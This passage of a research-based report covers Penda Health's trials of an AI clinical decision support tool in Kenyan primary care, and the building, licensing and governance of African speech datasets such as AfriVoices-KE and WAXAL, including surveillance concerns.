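In 2019 and 2020, before it used AI, Penda added fixed reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. Together with other improvements, these raised adherence to national guidelines from the national level of 40% to over 90% within a year. Its first AI tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice.

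*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how Penda redesigned its decision support tool. The new version runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes. It shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

The developers needed many attempts to get the details right. They first planned to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and was reluctant to change it. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories and suggested tests that the clinics did not offer. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow to be useful, so engineers reworked it to respond in under three seconds on average.

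In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of the written records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
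| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These results exclude the first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians were leaving many red warnings unresolved. Penda then appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their responses to warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the equivalent share among clinicians without the tool stayed at about 40%. The coaching probably helped, but engineers had also made the tool faster and more selective, so the study can't separate the two effects.

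The size of the benefit is uncertain. The doctors rated visits from written records alone, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

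Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) made patients' health the main outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

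Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit for patients, although a small one remains possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

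Some benefits are also too rare for a trial of this size to measure. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart problem, which a specialist confirmed, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home.

The trial did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' work. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Several factors probably explain why patients' health did not clearly improve as a result. Many patients recover regardless of the clinician's diagnosis or treatment plan, and two weeks may be too short for other benefits to appear. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians may have followed its advice less closely than they did after Penda's coaching campaign.

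The doctors also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had given a red warning. They judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of these cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. An audit of 100 cases from the tool's first version had found no harmful advice, but a sample that small could not rule out a rate of 3%. Clinicians could reject the advice, and the trial's reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

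GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. That saving would more than cover the model's fee but may not cover building and supporting the tool. Penda is a private urban network that already audits its clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards could benefit more, since they have more mistakes to prevent. But those clinics are also less likely to have the electronic records that AI Consult depends on.

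## Collecting the missing data, and who controls it

ReadAI's developers recorded thousands of hours of children's speech for a single tool. Most organisations cannot afford to do this and depend on datasets that others have made. Researchers in Africa have built several large ones since 2021, and their work has intensified a dispute over who should own such data and who may profit from it.

### Making a speech dataset

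African Next Voices is a project to record speech in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part, which collected about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,677 people. The team chose Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali because they cover Kenya's main language families and have many speakers.

The team then had to choose dialects. For Kalenjin, it recorded only the two largest groups, Nandi and Kipsigis, which account for 60–70% of about 6.3 million speakers, so the dataset leaves out the dialects of around two million people. The team favoured dialects common in broadcasting and other formal media because more people understand them. But dialects that are rarely broadcast are probably missing from other data too.

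Local mobilisers, often respected in their communities, invited people to take part. The team wanted at least 15% of speakers to come from each of five age groups, so at least 45% should have been 40 or older, but fewer than 9% of the contributors whose age is known were over 40. About 64% of all contributors had gone on to tertiary education, and under 3% had only primary schooling. The recording app also worked badly on older, cheaper phones. People with little schooling, who may need voice software most, are therefore scarce in the data.

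Contributors had to read and agree to the project's terms before opening an account. Many were uneasy about giving their identity and phone numbers, which the team needed to pay them. Consent of this kind is also hard to withdraw after publication, because the team can delete its own copy of a speaker's voice but not the copies other people have downloaded.

About a quarter of the recordings are of people reading sentences aloud. In the rest, people talk for up to 90 seconds about a picture or a question. Reading is cheaper because the transcript already exists, but it lacks the pauses, repetitions and switches between languages found in ordinary speech. Reviewers rejected 1.5–5% of the read recordings and 6–17% of the spontaneous ones, mostly for poor sound. Native speakers then transcribed the spontaneous speech word for word, and others checked the transcripts. When the team described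 the dataset, it had transcribed all the spontaneous Maasai and Somali but only 60% of the Dholuo.

Speakers earned 2,000 Kenyan shillings (about $16) per approved hour, transcribers 5,000 ($38) and transcript reviewers 3,500 ($27). If all three rates are per hour of audio, as seems likely, an hour of transcribed speech costs about $81 in these payments alone, and the speaker receives a fifth of that. The average contributor supplied 39 minutes and so earned about $10.

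The full cost is much higher. TRT Global's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* reports that African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $244 an hour. Mobilisers, travel, software and staff presumably account for much of the difference. Even $244 is probably too low, since *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which introduces Meta's speech-recognition models, reports that Meta also supported the project.

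Pay varies widely between projects. Translators for *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a Nigerian speech-translation dataset, were paid 50 cents a sentence, while the Kenyan team paid 8 cents. The Nigerian team calls its pay fair, and the Kenyan team says its rates were above the minimum wage.

### What the recordings do for accuracy

The best evidence that such datasets improve software comes from WAXAL, which Google and five African partners collected between January 2021 and March 2024. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 14,000 hours of people talking about pictures in 19 languages. Paid local experts transcribed only about 2,340 of those hours. The dataset also includes studio recordings for building synthetic voices, which bring the total to 27 languages.

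Because the data is open, people outside the project could test it. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), mostly at Carnegie Mellon University Africa, used it to train more than 100 speech-recognition models. The best existing model covering all 19 languages, made by Meta, had an average word error rate of 52.3%. A smaller model from the same family reached 31.5% after training on WAXAL.

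| Language | Best model without WAXAL training | Smaller Meta model trained on WAXAL |
|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Amharic | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Lingala | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 69.2% |

The gains range from very large to none. In Luganda, the error rate fell from about one word in three to one in nine. In Lingala, an older Meta model was already as good as anything the team trained, and transcripts in Ikposo remained unusable. The researchers also tried using a model on a language left out of its training, but this was no substitute for training on the language itself, so each language needs its own recordings.

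These tests used recordings from WAXAL, so they favour models trained on it. On read speech in six of the languages, the same training raised the smaller model's error rate from 36.7% to 42.0%. Diack and colleagues got better results with OpenAI's Whisper, whose error rate on a separate collection of recordings fell from 128% to 68%. The rate can exceed 100% when software adds words that nobody said. However, Whisper was already so inaccurate in those languages that training could hardly make it worse, and 68% is still far too high for a health advice line.

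### The joint commitment of 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation published a joint commitment to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. It has 60 signatories, according to the foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF, the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry and Britain's foreign ministry. Several organisations that collect language data also signed, among them AI4Bharat, the Indian company Karya and Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers. Neither Meta nor any Chinese AI company is on the list, although regional developers have built on models from Meta and Alibaba.

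The signatories undertake to work together in four areas:

- building shared language data under open licences
- measuring progress with tests
- turning the data into models and applications that any developer can use
- protecting privacy, consent and "data sovereignty", which usually means a community's or country's right to control its own data.

The Gates Foundation's commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, also acknowledges that people need electricity, an internet connection and a cheap device.

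The commitment has no list of languages, no budget and no individual pledges, and the signatories will work out its structure over the coming year. A secretariat will track each signatory's promises, and the Gates Foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps, according to Pollard (2026) in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*.

The text also does not define how well AI has to work for a person to count as able to use it. If Bengali counts as under-represented, a low standard would add hundreds of millions of people almost immediately, because the best models already write it fairly well. A high standard for speech would be hard to meet in five years. WAXAL took more than three years to cover 27 languages, and the models trained on it still get almost a third of words wrong.

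A goal measured by the number of people reached also favours large languages. If the signatories reached 99% of the 3.4 billion, the 34 million people they missed could include the speakers of thousands of small languages. Publishing results for each language alongside the total would show whether small languages were being missed.

Funding for this work is growing but is still small relative to its aims. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) recorded a grant of almost $5 million over 40 months for models and tools to serve a billion speakers of African languages, or about half a cent per person. The companies also have a commercial reason to take part, since a product that works in more languages can reach more customers. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

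### Open data and its critics

The case for open data is that any developer can use it without asking permission, so a nurse in Kampala who wants a Luganda advice line doesn't have to negotiate with Google. Other researchers can also check claims about the data, as Olufemi and colleagues did. They built their best models on a model that Meta had released freely, and then published their own models. In this case, a large company had helped pay for African speech data, and researchers in Africa got a useful model in return.

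Critics respond that giving everyone the same permission to use data does not benefit everyone equally. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, argue that open licences assume everyone has similar means to use the data. A company with thousands of chips can turn free recordings into a product within weeks, while a start-up in the country where the recordings were made may not be able to afford the computing. The company could then sell the product to the speakers, who received a few dollars each or nothing for their recordings.

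The African partners who collected recordings for the WAXAL speech dataset kept full ownership of them. But the dataset's Creative Commons licence, CC BY, lets anyone use it for any purpose, including profit, if they credit the source. The partners could also offer the same recordings on other terms, but few companies would pay for data they can download for free.

Much of the objection concerns data that companies took without asking. Nick Couldry, co-author of a book on the subject, told Axios that taking data because it is "just out there" is "a deeply colonial act". That criticism applies much more to web scraping than to projects such as AfriVoices-KE, which asked people first and paid them. The narrower objection to open licences is that people who agreed to be recorded may still have no say in how others use the recordings and no share of the earnings.

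Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, takes the strongest position for community control. Its founding idea is *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship: looking after the Māori language on behalf of its people rather than treating it as property for sale. In slides from a 2022 talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona explains that Te Hiku built its own models because large technology companies saw no money in the language. He also advises communities not to store recordings on "free" platforms such as YouTube.

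Te Hiku began by explaining its plans to elders and recording their voices. It then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and supplied over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The licence promised contributors that Te Hiku would use the data only to benefit Māori people. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that the resulting software is 92% accurate in Māori and 82% accurate when speakers mix it with English. Community control evidently doesn't have to make the technology worse, and promising it may make people more willing to contribute.

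Collecting and controlling their own data takes money, and few language communities have as much as Te Hiku, which had received $15 million by the time of Mahelona's talk. A newer Māori project had less, and its model runs on computing power that a Wellington company donated for one year. The project's leader, Keegan, is discussing guardianship of a synthetic voice with the three tribes of the woman who supplied the voice.

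Te Hiku's position resembles the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data about Indigenous peoples should benefit them as a group, they should have authority over its use, and those who use it are accountable to them. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds guidance on whether others should use the data and who decides.

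Authority to control is easier to apply where a recognised body can exercise it. The Māori people have tribal institutions, and New Zealand law recognises their language as a treasure that belongs to them. More than 25 million people in several countries speak Somali, and no organisation could give permission for all of them. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that her colleagues often ask who owns a language and who can give permission, and that she does not have the answer.

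Even a well-meant licence can give control to the wrong people. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, the lawyer Melissa Omino distinguished the communities that keep a language alive from those that make datasets. A university that owns a collection of Dholuo recordings belongs to the second group, and nothing obliges it to consult the fishermen and market traders who speak in them.

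### Licences with different terms for different users

Several groups have tried to find a middle way between open and closed data by writing licences that favour some users over others.

| Licence | Who can use the data freely | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Anyone | Credit the source |
| Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) | Users in Africa and other developing countries | Share modified versions on the same terms and only within those countries; users elsewhere face other terms, including sharing benefits |
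| Esethu | Researchers anywhere and African companies | Other companies pay a fee, which funds new data in the same language |
| Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licences | Those whose use benefits Māori people | One bars surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori text or speech |

Such licences can increase the amount of data available. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, with English translations. The team did not release them because no existing licence would have returned benefits to the people who created the data. Researchers who would prefer fully open data still gain from such a licence if the alternative is no release.

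However, geography is a crude measure of who deserves a discount. Under the Esethu licence, a large South African bank would use the data free while a three-person company in Peru would pay. NOODL avoids that problem by including all developing countries, but it still gives a rich company in Lagos better terms than a refugee group in London that wants to build a translation tool. Restrictions on sharing also make datasets hard to combine, since a developer who trains one model on ten languages may have to satisfy several incompatible licences.

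The income is uncertain too. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand their isiXhosa dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly fees start at 1% of what the original data cost and grow by 20% each quarter. Fees for the whole year would then come to

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%) ≈ 16% of the original cost

If new recordings cost as much per hour as the first ones, this would pay for about 1.6 more hours, not 883. The licence may still be useful as a statement of fair terms, but it is unlikely to replace grants.

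Licensing practice varies even within one institution. Maseno University in Kenya used NOODL for Dholuo data in 2025, according to *NOODL* by CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. AfriVoices-KE, a Maseno-led dataset that also contains Dholuo, uses CC BY. The joint commitment promises both open licences and data sovereignty but doesn't explain which takes priority when a community wants to restrict its data. It asks for "non-proprietary" data to be open, which might let communities keep theirs closed, but it doesn't define the term.

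### When better recognition makes surveillance easier

More representative data can harm the people it represents. Chair warns that states and companies could use language data to understand what people are saying and to increase surveillance. Similarly, if facial recognition software often confuses members of a minority, adding their photographs to its training data would make it more effective for tracking them.

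Better speech recognition would help a security service search recorded calls just as much as it helps a mother get an answer from a health line. Suppose the service is searching for a person's name, and the software mishears names as often as other words. With the improvement in WAXAL's results, from a word error rate of 52.3% to 31.5%, it would catch 69% of the mentions instead of 48%.

Poor recognition doesn't reliably protect people, because police may still act on the results, and inaccurate software leads them to the wrong people more often. Better data reduces these mistakes but also makes it easier to track the person police are looking for. Whether a group gains overall depends mainly on who uses the software and what the law allows them to do. Chair points out that some countries where people are collecting data have weak data-protection laws.

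Many dataset makers respond by restricting how their data can be used. AfriVoices-KE prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, and *NaijaS2ST* plans to ban attempts to identify speakers. Te Hiku's licence for its speech software forbids surveillance and tracking, according to *How Indigenous Communities Protecting Data* (2024). Such terms give an honest company a clear rule and may deter a cautious one. They offer little protection against police or intelligence agencies, which can work in secret and may have legal exemptions. It is also hard to prove which recordings went into a finished model. AfriVoices-KE's prohibition may be unenforceable as well, because CC BY on its own allows any use and a court might not enforce a separate disclaimer.

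A community can also refuse to take part. Chair has met people who did not want their language digitised, and she argues that projects should record and respect such refusals. In some families, younger people wanted to collect the language to connect with relatives, but elders said no. Whichever side prevails, the other loses its say over its own language. Refusal also protects a large group less than a small one. A state that wants to monitor a language with millions of speakers can record broadcasts and phone calls itself, while the speakers who refused would go without a health line that works in their language.

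Benefit sharing, as in the Esethu licence, makes the exchange fairer by paying speakers or funding more recordings, but it doesn't protect anyone from being tracked. The money could also add to the pressure on poor communities to accept a risk that richer ones would refuse.

Dataset makers can reduce some risks by withholding certain information. WAXAL labels each recording with a speaker number, partly so that researchers can avoid testing a model on voices it was trained on. The same labels would help someone train software to recognise individuals by voice. A project could make this harder by dividing the recordings into training and test sets itself and withholding the speaker numbers. The data would remain just as useful for transcription, so this would not stop a government from transcribing what people say.
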